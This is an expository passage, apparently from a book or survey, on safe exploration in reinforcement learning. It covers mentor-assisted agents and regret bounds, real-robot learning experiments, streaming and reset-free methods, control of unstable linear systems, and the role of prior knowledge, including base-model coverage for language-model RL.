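An agent can also get information from a prior over the dynamics, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 method. Their agent doesn't ask for help, but the method has no regret bound. One rule for safe exploration is to take only actions that will probably allow the agent to return to its present state. A robot with good prior information about ramps and ledges could use this rule to explore a building. But the risks add up. If each exploratory step has an independent 1 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance that 100 such steps are all reversible is only 37 per cent.

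A more cautious rule, the opposite of optimism, is to assume the worst outcome the evidence allows. Without prior information, the evidence can never rule out disaster from an untried action, so this agent never tries anything new and can go only where its prior allows.

Grinsztajn and co-authors proposed in 2021 that an agent could learn which steps are irreversible from the order in which states occur. If one state always comes before another, the agent probably can't get back from the second to the first. This can help an agent that has records of many trips, but in the lock without resets, the agent gets its first record of an irreversible step from the press that ends the attempt.

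The third source of knowledge is a mentor. Kosoy argues that handling traps always requires prior knowledge, but that for any task a person can do, somebody already has that knowledge. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as a formal rule, but a person can still show the agent what to do.

### What a mentor is worth in the lock

Suppose a mentor knows the code and presses the correct button whenever the agent asks. If the agent asks at all 20 positions, it always opens the lock. Each question it skips halves its chance, so with 17 questions it succeeds one time in eight. It can't ask fewer questions without lowering its chance, because the code contains 20 independent yes-or-no facts and each answer reveals only one.

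The arrangement becomes worthwhile if the agent must open the lock repeatedly. Suppose the lock returns the agent to position 1 after each success, while the dead state remains permanent. The agent asks 20 questions during the first attempt and none afterward. After 1,000 openings, it has asked a question on roughly one press in a thousand.

In larger environments, the agent has to decide when to ask a mentor for help and cope with imperfect mentors. Three theoretical results show what an agent can achieve under different assumptions.

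### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. It starts with a prior over computable environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn about both if the mentor took over for periods of many different lengths. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

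If Mentee's horizon stays bounded, the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Both results depend on Mentee's priors containing a finite amount of uncertainty. If Mentee kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would have to gain an infinite amount of information. Once there is almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, Mentee can predict accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, and it will not choose a policy that it expects to earn less.

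The researchers tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Some cells contained dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than this mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents: Inq, BayesExp and one that used posterior sampling. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

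The mentor was a poor guide to the rewards but never walked into a trap, so it supplied the information about traps that the other agents lacked. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a mentor who sometimes walks into one. All the agents also knew in advance that each cell was empty or contained a wall, a dispenser or a trap, which made learning much easier than in an arbitrary computable environment.

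Like asymptotic optimality, Mentee's guarantee does not rule out traps, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's present position. If Mentee is already trapped, the mentor would do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. Mentee could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly expects an unfamiliar action to be harmless.

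### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy proved a regret bound that fully counts irreversible mistakes. At each step, the agent can act or delegate to an advisor. Its regret is the difference between its reward and the reward of the best policy followed from the start.

The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best attainable long-run reward, and in every state it must have at least some minimum probability, say 1 per cent, of taking a best action. Such an advisor can still perform badly. If no action is dangerous, for example, an advisor that chooses at random meets both conditions, so an agent that always delegates to it may earn very little.

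The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor would behave in it.

1. At the start of each interval, draw one hypothesis according to the current probabilities and adopt its best policy, as in posterior sampling.
2. Before each step, check the policy's action against every remaining hypothesis. If the advisor might take this action under all of them, the action is safe under all of them, so take it.
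3. Otherwise, delegate the step and observe what the advisor does.
4. Update the probabilities and delete any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

Delegation gradually becomes unnecessary because each delegation provides at least a minimum amount of information, and with $N$ hypotheses the total amount to learn is limited, in proportion to $\log N$.

The agent can take small risks because it deletes unlikely hypotheses. If it kept every hypothesis, it might have to delegate forever because of a one-in-a-billion danger. But it may delete the true hypothesis by mistake, and then nothing protects it from a trap. The guarantee therefore limits the probability of disaster but doesn't reduce it to zero.

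For a discount factor $\gamma$, the average loss per step is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows roughly like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent's horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on its average loss falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises tenfold. The bounds also grow like $N^{3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the lock with a million possible codes, this factor is about a billion, although 20 questions are enough. Kosoy expected better bounds to be possible, for instance in terms of the number of states.

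### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A physical machine almost never returns to exactly the same state, and nobody can list all the environments it might be in. Plaut and co-authors therefore used an assumption about similarity instead of a list of hypotheses about the environment.

Their 2024 paper considers only the avoidance of catastrophe. The agent's score is its probability of completing the whole run without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe per step survives 1,000 steps only 37 per cent of the time. The total risk over a run has to approach zero as runs get longer.

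Plaut and colleagues first proved that a mentor alone doesn't guarantee this. In general, an agent that asks the mentor on an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The mentor's behaviour must also follow a pattern that the agent can learn, such as "stop if an obstacle is closer than a certain distance". The agent has to know what kind of pattern to look for, but not the distance.

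The 2025 work extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards. It allows infinitely many states, irreversible actions and a single unbroken run. Regret is the reward the mentor would have earned over $T$ steps minus the reward the agent earns, with both starting from the same state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is about $T$.

The central assumption is *local generalization*. Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$, and let $P(s,a)$ be the probabilities of the next states after action $a$. For some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

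$$\big\|P(s,\pi^m(s))-P(s,\pi^m(s'))\big\|\le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

The left side measures how much the outcome in $s$ changes if the agent uses the mentor's action for $s'$ instead of the mentor's action for $s$. Suppose the mentor told a robot to turn left when it was a metre from a staircase. At 99 centimetres, turning left should be almost as good as whatever the mentor would choose there. With $L=0.5$ per metre, turning left instead would change the probability of any outcome by at most half a percentage point.

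Plaut and colleagues' algorithm works like this:

1. Predict the mentor's action in the present state, using earlier answers.
2. Among the states where the agent asked for help because they were unfamiliar and the mentor took that action, find the one closest to the present state.
3. If it is further away than a set distance, ask the mentor, take the action the mentor gives, and store the state and the answer.
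4. If it is close enough, take the predicted action. Occasionally ask anyway, to improve later predictions.

The agent never uses the rewards it receives, but it can still earn nearly as much as the mentor because its total chance of departing from the mentor's course is small. If that chance is 0.001 over a million steps, the expected loss is only about 1,000.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

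$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is less than 1, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question both go to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions.

In practice, the exponent is a serious limitation. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table shows how long a machine that takes 10 steps a second must run before the formula, ignoring constants, gives one question for every ten steps.

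| Dimensions | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 1 million | 28 hours |
| 3 | 100 million | 116 days |
| 10 | $10^{22}$ | 32 trillion years |

The number of questions grows so quickly because the agent needs an answer near every place it might go. Ten answers can cover a line at intervals of a tenth of its length, but covering a ten-dimensional space at the same spacing takes ten billion. Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for environments where every mistake is recoverable, so the danger alone doesn't explain this growth. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

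The agent also has to measure similarity correctly. Suppose doctors treat a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray very differently from a 3-millimetre one. An agent that compares spots by size alone would treat the two cases as similar and might not ask for help when it should. In the lock with a camera, pictures of positions 7 and 8 may look more alike than two pictures of position 7 in different light. An agent that compares pixels could then use the answer for position 7 at position 8, where that answer is wrong half the time. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure distances perfectly, and compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

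They also want to study agents that have no mentor but can learn from mistakes that are serious without being fatal. For example, someone who recovers from bad food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. Their current model doesn't include this kind of learning, because the agent gets information only by asking.

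## Learning on real machines without a simulator

Robots have learned to walk, turn valves and play video games from 20 minutes to nine hours of their own experience. The worst-case formula gave 32 years for an environment with 1,000 states. The robots learned faster partly because their tasks were easier. Rewards rose with every small improvement, and mistakes did no lasting damage. Their designers also gave them a lot of help in advance.

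### What a physical trial costs

A physical robot keeps moving while its agent computes, whereas most software benchmarks pause until the agent has chosen an action. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Atari games by moving a real joystick while it watches the screen through a camera. The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after a picture appears, which is close to human reaction time and doesn't include the time a neural network needs to choose an action. At 30 frames a second, this delay lasts about five frames, so the joystick may still be carrying out an old command when the next picture arrives. The picture alone would therefore not satisfy the Markov condition, so the agent also receives a summary of its recent actions.

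Real experience also comes slowly, so the agent has to learn as much as it can from each step. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) taught a four-legged A1 robot to walk. Their agent stores its past steps and makes 20 updates to its value estimates after each new one. The robot acts 20 times a second, which leaves 0.05 seconds for all 20 updates. One version of the program ran at only 7.5 steps a second, while the final version was fast enough for 120.

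Exploration wears out hardware. On the joystick robot, screws came loose, the plastic gears in the motors wore down and a plastic connector broke. The joystick itself then wore out, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble. Javed and colleagues traced this to jerky movements and chose gentler motor settings. But with these settings, a blocked motor drew more and more current until somebody had to restart it by hand. They solved this by adding a reflex that the agent can't override, which stops the motor from pushing for a millisecond if the current exceeds 1,200 milliamperes. The robots then ran for weeks without significant wear.

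People often have to supervise a robot and put it back after a failed attempt, and they also need a way to measure success. Smith and colleagues first rewarded forward speed relative to the robot's own body, and the robot learned to dive onto its head because falling headfirst counted as moving forward. They then rewarded speed along the ground instead. Indoors, a virtual-reality tracking system could measure this speed. Outdoors, the robot had to estimate it from its own sensors, and the estimates were consistently too low. The joystick robot reads its rewards from coded markers beside the game picture.

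### Nine hours to turn a valve, twenty minutes to walk

Reinforcement learning on real machines predates deep learning. In 1992, Benbrahim and co-authors used it to control a ball on a beam. In 2004, Kohl and Stone had a Sony AIBO robot dog adjust the parameters of a hand-designed gait. That year, Tedrake and co-authors worked with a robot built so that it could walk even with its controller switched off. In the late 2010s, Sergey Levine, Dmitry Kalashnikov and their co-authors ran large studies in which robot arms learned to grasp objects from real attempts. Many other researchers turned to simulation because they thought collecting real experience would be too slow.

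The time robots needed to learn to walk then fell quickly. In 2019, Haarnoja and co-authors trained the Minitaur, a simple robot with two motors per leg, in about two hours. A later team reduced the number of steps needed by more than half, partly by updating the agent after every step instead of between episodes. In 2022, the DayDreamer project trained an A1, which has three motors per leg, in an hour. The agent started without a model but learned one and used it to generate extra practice. Smith and colleagues trained the same type of robot in only 20 minutes with a model-free method.

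On flat ground, their robot mostly shuffled backwards at first. It could inch forward after 5 minutes and took large, unsteady steps after 10. After 15 minutes it walked more cautiously and kept its balance. All four runs on this surface succeeded, as did single runs on a memory-foam mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a layer of bark about a foot deep. On the bark, the robot learned to kick its front legs to dig itself out.

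Robot hands took longer. Robohub's *Dexterous manipulation with reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a three-fingered hand, costing less than $2,500, that learned to turn a valve in about nine hours. The same method took eight hours to learn to flip a block. The exploratory movements heated the hands quickly, so the researchers had to pause to prevent damage.

The table compares the main experiments. All the walking robots and the valve-turning hands also had rewards that people had designed.

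| Experiment | Machine | Real experience | Resets | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, Haarnoja and co-authors (2019) | Minitaur | 2 hours, 160,000 steps | By hand | Motion-capture system |
| Walking, Ha and co-authors (2020) | Minitaur | 1.5 hours, 60,000 steps per direction | Engineered | Motion-capture system |
| Walking, DayDreamer (2022) | A1 | 1 hour, 72,000 steps | None | Joint position controller |
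| Walking, Smith and colleagues | A1 | 20 minutes, 20,000 steps | Get-up policy from earlier work | Narrow joint ranges, settings tuned in simulation |
| Turning a valve, Robohub | Three-fingered hand | 9 hours | Automatic mechanism | None |
| The same, with demonstrations | Three-fingered hand | Under 4 hours | Automatic mechanism | A person moves the fingers through the task |
| Valve and beads, *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* | Three-fingered hand | Several hours, unattended | None | Images of success |
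| Six Atari games, Javed and colleagues | Joystick robot | 5.5 hours per game, about 600,000 frames | New game in software | Preset joystick positions, motor reflex |

The robots and the standards of success differ, so the falling times for walking don't measure progress in algorithms alone.

### How close these experiments come to the pure case

Smith and colleagues trained their walking policy without simulated experience, but they used a simulator to design the system. They tested several values for joint damping. Low damping made the robot unstable, and high damping kept it from reaching the target speed. They also kept each joint within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a default position. Without this limit, the simulated robot made no progress. On the real robot, they changed the default position after finding a pose that led to fewer failures.

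The reward made exploration much easier than in the combination lock. Standing still earned half the maximum, and the reward rose steadily as the robot approached its target speed, so even a slight improvement increased it. When the robot fell, it got up with a policy from an earlier project that had used about a million simulated steps. When it reached the edge of the training area, a person lifted it and turned it around.

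The hand in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* came closer to learning by trial and error alone. It practised overnight with nobody present and no reset mechanism, used a camera instead of special instruments, and learned its reward from pictures of successful outcomes. But it worked in a small space on fairly simple tasks, and a bead or a valve stays within reach after most mistakes.

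In *Fully Autonomous Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Mobile Manipulation*, Orbik, Sun and Devin describe a mobile robot that learned in a less controlled environment, picking up objects as it tidied a room. Its designers had it concentrate on grasping before it learned to navigate. It could then save time by skipping areas where it predicted with high confidence that there was nothing to grasp. The designers compared it with a hand-written program, which was good at finding white socks but also headed for the white pattern on a carpet. The learning robot eventually collected objects faster than this program.

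The joystick robot needed the least human attention. Its experiments ran for about 145 hours in total without intervention, and the agent learned all six games with the same settings. It explored simply, by taking a random action about 1.6 per cent of the time. But the games ran in an emulator, so a lost game did no damage and the next one started automatically. Javed and colleagues report average reward instead of game scores, which makes it hard to compare the robot with agents trained in software.

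DayDreamer, the joystick robot and the hand with the beads all learned without demonstrations or a ready-made simulator. None of their tasks required finding a rare reward through a long sequence of correct actions or avoiding a permanent trap without prior knowledge of it.

### Learning from each step only once

The agent in *Physical Atari* stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. A *streaming* agent instead updates itself from its latest step and then discards that step, so it needs little memory and can run on a small onboard computer. Streaming was normal in early reinforcement learning, but it often fails with neural networks. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) reports such failures both for classical streaming methods and for algorithms such as PPO and DQN when they have to learn from one step at a time.

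One cause is that a single unusual step can change the network too much, with no other data to balance it. Suppose the agent's prediction of future reward is wrong by $\delta$. The update changes the list of network weights $w$ by

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\delta\,z$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $z$ is an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of how strongly each weight affected the agent's recent outputs. The trace lets a reward change weights that mattered several steps earlier, even though the agent has discarded those steps. Elsayed and colleagues limit the learning rate to

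$$\alpha\le\frac{1}{\kappa\,\max(|\delta|,1)\,\|z\|_1}$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace and $\kappa$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The changes to all the weights together can then never exceed $1/\kappa$. If $\kappa=2$, $\delta=5$ and the trace adds up to 1,000, the learning rate can be at most 0.0001, and the total change is 0.5. An error ten times as large would still change the weights by at most 0.5. Their method, Stream-X, combines limits of this kind with ways of keeping the network's inputs and internal signals on a steady scale.

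Streaming agents have learned simple tasks on real robots. Vasan and co-authors trained a robot arm to reach for targets and a Roomba to navigate, both from scratch. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) consider walking and handling objects too difficult and inefficient to learn from scratch by streaming. They first trained a four-legged robot with an ordinary method, then used streaming to help it adapt to a stuck leg, a slippery floor or a shifted goal. Streaming raised the success rate by up to 90 per cent over the original policy. It was less reliable for handling objects, where performance declined over time. The walking robot was simulated, so the result doesn't show how much a physical one would be damaged while adapting.

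### Practising without resets

A robot that is learning to close a door can't practise again until somebody opens it. *Reset-free learning* often solves this with a second policy that undoes the work of the first:

1. The forward policy tries to close the door for a fixed number of steps.
2. The backward policy takes over and earns its reward by opening the door.
3. The forward policy tries again, and both keep learning from their own attempts.

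*Leave No Trace* used a backward policy of this type. The hand that practised overnight instead used a *perturbation controller*, which was rewarded for moving the objects into arrangements the robot had rarely seen. Without this controller, the robot could get stuck in one arrangement, or reach the goal and stay there because that earns the most reward. It would then never learn to succeed from other starting positions.

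In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and co-authors measured how much ordinary algorithms depend on resets. They trained a simulated cheetah to run and a simulated fish to swim to a target. When they increased the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000, performance on both tasks fell sharply.

The cheetah could in principle run forever, but it learned poorly without resets because each value estimate relied on the estimate for the next step, and this chain became extremely long. When the researchers cut the chain every 1,000 steps, the cheetah learned well again. The same change didn't solve the problem for the fish. Once it had reached the target, it had to get away again before it could practise, which made exploration much harder.

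They then compared several methods on simulated robot tasks. The table gives the final success rates on three of the tasks, averaged over five runs. Most methods had resets only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The last row shows an ordinary algorithm that had resets about a thousand times as often. All the methods had a few demonstrations of these tasks.

| Method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
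|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and backward policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Perturbation controller | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Curriculum of practice tasks | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary algorithm, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reset-free methods were enough for the mug and the door but almost useless for the peg, and they made no progress on a set of kitchen tasks. Frequent resets keep an agent close to its starting position and its goal, whereas the agents without them spent much of their time elsewhere. The gripper that moved the mug drifted into the corners of the table, and the peg got stuck around the box it was supposed to enter.

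This wider experience made the agents less sensitive to their starting position. When the researchers started the mug task from random positions, the agent trained with frequent resets lost 37.4 per cent of its performance, compared with 14.3 per cent for the agent with a backward policy and 2 per cent for the one with a curriculum.

Those success rates measure the policy after training. The ranking changes when methods are compared by reward during training, which matters if the robot has to be useful while it learns. By that measure, the ordinary algorithm with rare resets was the best of the reset-free group on two of six tasks. It tended to stay at the goal and collect reward, while the other methods deliberately left the goal to practise.

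A backward policy cannot undo an irreversible action. If a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach, it cannot bring the object back, just as no button leads out of the lock's dead state. Sharma and co-authors let the agent request outside help in such cases.

In the version of *single-life learning* that Annie Chen and co-authors proposed in 2022, an agent with data from earlier experience enters an unfamiliar situation and has to complete its task once, in a single unbroken run. A walking robot that damages a leg far from help is in roughly this position. It has to find a way to its destination before it gets stuck or falls, but it doesn't need a policy that works repeatedly.

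### An unstable system with no controller supplied

Control theory has exact results on the cost of learning in a single run. In a *linear system*, the state $x_t$ is a list of $n$ numbers, such as the angles and speeds of a machine's joints, and $u_t$ is the list of motor commands. The next state is

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$$

The matrix $A$ describes what the machine does by itself, and $B$ describes what the motors add. The agent doesn't know either matrix. The system is unstable if small deviations grow when nobody corrects them, as with a broom balanced on a hand. A *stabilising controller* is a rule for choosing $u_t$ that brings the state back towards zero. Most theory about learning in such systems assumes that the agent already has one.

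If the agent doesn't know the matrix $A$, it needs about $n$ steps to learn it, because $A$ contains $n^2$ unknown numbers and each step reveals only $n$. If an initial deviation of 1 millimetre doubles at every step, it reaches about 1 metre after 10 steps and 1 kilometre after 20. With 50 numbers in the state, the deviation would exceed a billion kilometres before the agent had identified the system, and a real machine would fall over or hit a wall long before that.

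An agent could try to correct the motion before it knows all of $A$, but Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that no algorithm can avoid an exponential cost in the worst case. In their proof, the agent can push every part of the state directly, so with a known $A$ it could cancel the motion in one step. They choose the entries of $A$ at random and make them large enough for the system to be strongly unstable. The state keeps moving in directions the agent hasn't tested, so the agent can't predict the next movement well enough to cancel it. If $n$ is large, the squared size of this untested part very probably at least doubles at each of the first $n/8$ steps. The total cost is then at least

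$$2^{\,n/8-1}$$

which is 512 for $n=80$ and about 560 trillion for $n=400$.

Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm whose regret over $T$ steps is the sum of a fixed amount, exponential in the size and difficulty of the system, and a term that grows like $T^{2/3}$. The average regret per step therefore goes to zero as $T$ grows. But the algorithm incurs the whole fixed amount at the beginning, which could destroy a physical machine. It also identifies the system with exponentially large motor commands, and Chen and Hazan left open whether smaller ones would be enough.

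The system deviates much less while the agent learns if most of it is stable. Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, showed that, under certain conditions, an agent only has to learn about the unstable directions. If 3 of 20 directions are unstable, it needs about 3 steps instead of 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the earlier example, the deviation would reach 8 millimetres instead of a kilometre. Their controller acts only once every several steps, so disturbances in the stable directions die out in between. They proved this for systems without noise, and *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2024) extends the approach to noisy ones.

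Resets avoid the problem more directly, because the agent can stop each run before the state grows too large. *Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems* (2025) uses many runs of at most ten time intervals each. The error in the estimated matrices shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs.

The walking robots in the table also had part of a stabilising controller from the start. Their agents chose target positions for the joints, and a conventional controller moved the joints there and damped the motion. The agents still had to learn to balance, but not to keep a single joint from swinging out of control.

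### Why most robots practise in simulation

Smith and colleagues compare their 20 minutes of training with work by Rudin and co-authors, who trained a walking robot in simulation in the same time. Many simulated robots practised at once, so those 20 minutes produced 80 hours of experience. Another project trained an A1 controller for 1.2 billion simulated steps, which took the computer about a day and would have taken a real robot four and a half months. OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube had 13,000 years of simulated practice, collected over several months. With this much experience, designers can expose a simulated robot to many surfaces, loads and faults, and it can fall millions of times without breaking.

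According to *Perceptive Mixed-Integer Footstep Control for Underactuated Bipedal Walking on Rough Terrain* (2025), Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots work in industry with a controller that combines reinforcement learning with conventional planning. The learned part selects the gait and foot placements, and the planner computes the whole-body movements.

Many developers who train robots to handle objects start from human demonstrations or large pre-trained models. A demonstration can show a robot a successful sequence of actions that the robot might take hours to find by chance. The valve-turning hand learned in less than half the time after a person had moved its fingers through the task. In simulated tests with 25 demonstrations per task, the same method learned up to 30 times faster than reinforcement learning alone.

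A simulator takes work to build, however, and it never matches the real world exactly. Designers often randomly vary the simulated friction, weights and delays so that the policy will also work on the real machine. This can make the policy too cautious, and the right variations for one task may be wrong for another. Soft materials are especially hard to simulate, but the three-fingered hand learned to turn a foam valve with the method it had used for a rigid one, without a model of how foam bends.

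Even a perfect model of a robot's design can miss differences between individual machines. Javed and colleagues trained agents on one joystick robot for six hours, then tested the policies on another of the same design, where they did worse in all six games. In *Pong*, the agent moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. When the researchers let agents continue learning on the new robot in two of the games, performance improved again.

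Current research therefore often uses both methods. *Simulation Distillation* (2026), for example, pre-trains a model of the environment in simulation so that a robot can adapt quickly to the real world. The millions of early mistakes happen in simulation, and the robot then uses its own experience to correct for the actual floor, materials and motors.

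## What prior knowledge is worth, and the case for doing without it

The robots that learned in the real world all had help from their designers, such as narrow joint limits or a reward that rose with every small improvement. Even so, some researchers argue that agents should rely less on human knowledge and learn mainly from their own experience. How far they can do this depends on which knowledge they can do without and how much experience they need to replace the rest.

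### Why no agent can start with nothing

Suppose a building has 20 doors, each either locked or unlocked, which makes 1,048,576 possible buildings. A robot with no prior knowledge might treat them all as equally likely. It tries ten doors and finds them all unlocked. That leaves 1,024 possible buildings, and the eleventh door is unlocked in 512 of them, so the robot has learned nothing about whether the eleventh door is unlocked.

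David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, and he and William Macready extended it to search problems in 1997. According to these *no-free-lunch* theorems, if all possible worlds count equally, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other in situations it hasn't seen. For every world in which a prediction comes true, there is another where the agent would have observed all the same things but the prediction fails.

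The robot can learn if it assumes that the doors have something in common. Suppose it believes that each door is unlocked with the same unknown probability $p$, and that every value of $p$ is equally likely at the start. After $n$ unlocked doors in a row, the probability that the next one is unlocked is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten doors this is 11/12, or 92 per cent. The assumption includes no facts about this building, but it is still prior knowledge, and it can be wrong. If a caretaker unlocks exactly ten of the 20 doors each morning, the eleventh door is certain to be locked.

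The regret bounds for directed exploration hold in every environment with a given number of states, provided that a state works the same way each time the agent returns to it and that the agent can recognise it. These conditions exclude almost all the worlds in Wolpert's average, so the bounds don't contradict his result.

An agent that generalises also depends on how its designer describes the world to it. If the robot's program describes each door by its floor and the time of day, "locked after six" is a short rule that a small network can find quickly. If the program gives only the door's serial number and the number of seconds since the robot was switched on, the same rule becomes long and complicated. The image networks in the Atari experiments apply the same filters all over the screen, and this builds in the assumption that a skull means much the same wherever it appears. Even a Bayesian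 agent that considers every computable environment needs a prior, and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows how much harm a bad choice can do.

"No prior knowledge" can therefore only mean no knowledge of the particular environment. General assumptions may help a lot, and an agent may not need human data to acquire them. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes an experiment by Yoav Levine, Kfir Dolev and co-authors in which two models started from scratch and trained together. One wrote short computer programs that produced sequences of symbols, and the other learned to predict each next symbol. The first model got feedback on how much its sequences helped the second one learn.

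The second model could afterwards predict real text, images, sounds, music, code and DNA to some extent, although it had never seen any. Its predictions improved with more computation, and it learned faster when the researchers trained it on real data. It had presumably acquired a general bias towards sequences that follow fairly simple rules, which carried over to the real data. The models were small, and the researchers emphasise that this method cannot teach a system any facts about reality.

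### What people bring to a new video game

People learn new games much faster than the Atari agents did. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied how much of this speed comes from what people already know. They asked 40 people to play an unfamiliar platform game without instructions. The players weren't told which figure they controlled and got no feedback until they finished. They needed just under a minute, or about 3,000 key inputs, because they could guess that ladders are for climbing, fire is dangerous and the princess is the goal.

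Another 40 people played the same game with new textures that hid these meanings. They took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A learning agent with a curiosity bonus needed about 4 million inputs for either version. It started with no knowledge of what a ladder was, so changing how the ladders looked did not slow it down.

Dubey and colleagues then made versions of another game that masked different kinds of knowledge. Some versions disguised what the objects were, and others hid which parts of the screen were objects or made identical things look different. Some of these changes slowed players drastically, in one case from 2 minutes to over 20. General assumptions were critical, such as that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

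Even the slowest players still knew that a game has a goal, that keys move something on the screen, and that a move that worked once will probably work again. A tenfold slowdown therefore probably understates what prior knowledge is worth. Players made 6,500 inputs in the first disguised game, still about 600 times fewer than the agent needed.

DQN's record shows a similar gap. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had more than five weeks of play. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) argues that people also learn something different, using the game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. Lake and co-authors conjecture that a competent player could switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, with little or no additional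 learning, because the player has a model of the game and can plan with it. DQN would largely have to start again, because it learns only how much each action is worth for the original goal.

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis and co-authors built such a model into an agent called EMPA. EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects of various kinds and that simple rules determine what happens when they meet. It infers these rules from what it observes, writes them as a program, and runs the program to plan its moves. In 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as efficiently as people did, in minutes of play.

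The built-in assumptions make the search much smaller. If a game has ten kinds of objects, there are only 45 pairs of different kinds to test, however many screens the game can produce. EMPA starts without a model of any particular game, but its designers gave it a language for describing games, and the test games fit that language. Its success shows how much the right assumptions can shrink the search, but not how an agent could find those assumptions by itself.

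### How likely the right answer must already be

A language model gets its prior knowledge from pre-training on text, which teaches it to assign a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Reinforcement learning can then improve this base model by having it write answers, scoring each one, and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can learn this way only if some of its answers are good.

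In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi measure this with a *coverage coefficient*. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $\pi^*$ be a near-optimal policy. The coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

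If only one answer is right, this is one divided by the base model's probability of giving it, which is also the average number of attempts the model needs to write it. The table applies this to a 20-token answer.

| Chance of each correct token | Chance of the whole answer | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 |
| 70% | 0.08% | About 1,250 |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |
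| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in $10^{94}$ | $10^{94}$ |

The fourth row is the combination lock with random pressing. The last row is an untrained model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Raising the base model's chance of picking each correct token from 50 to 70 per cent makes the search more than 800 times shorter.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi distinguish between data (the number of answers that receive a score) and computation (the number of times the algorithm queries the base model). They study models whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of known features, so the score of one answer also gives information about others. The agent can therefore in principle learn from few scores even if coverage is poor. But they prove that computation must still grow with the coverage coefficient for any algorithm that learns about the base model by sampling from it, since the algorithm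 has to find the informative answers among all the others.

The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many answers from the base model and uses them to choose a small, varied set to score. It needs close to the minimum amount of data, and it runs efficiently when the base model's coverage is good.

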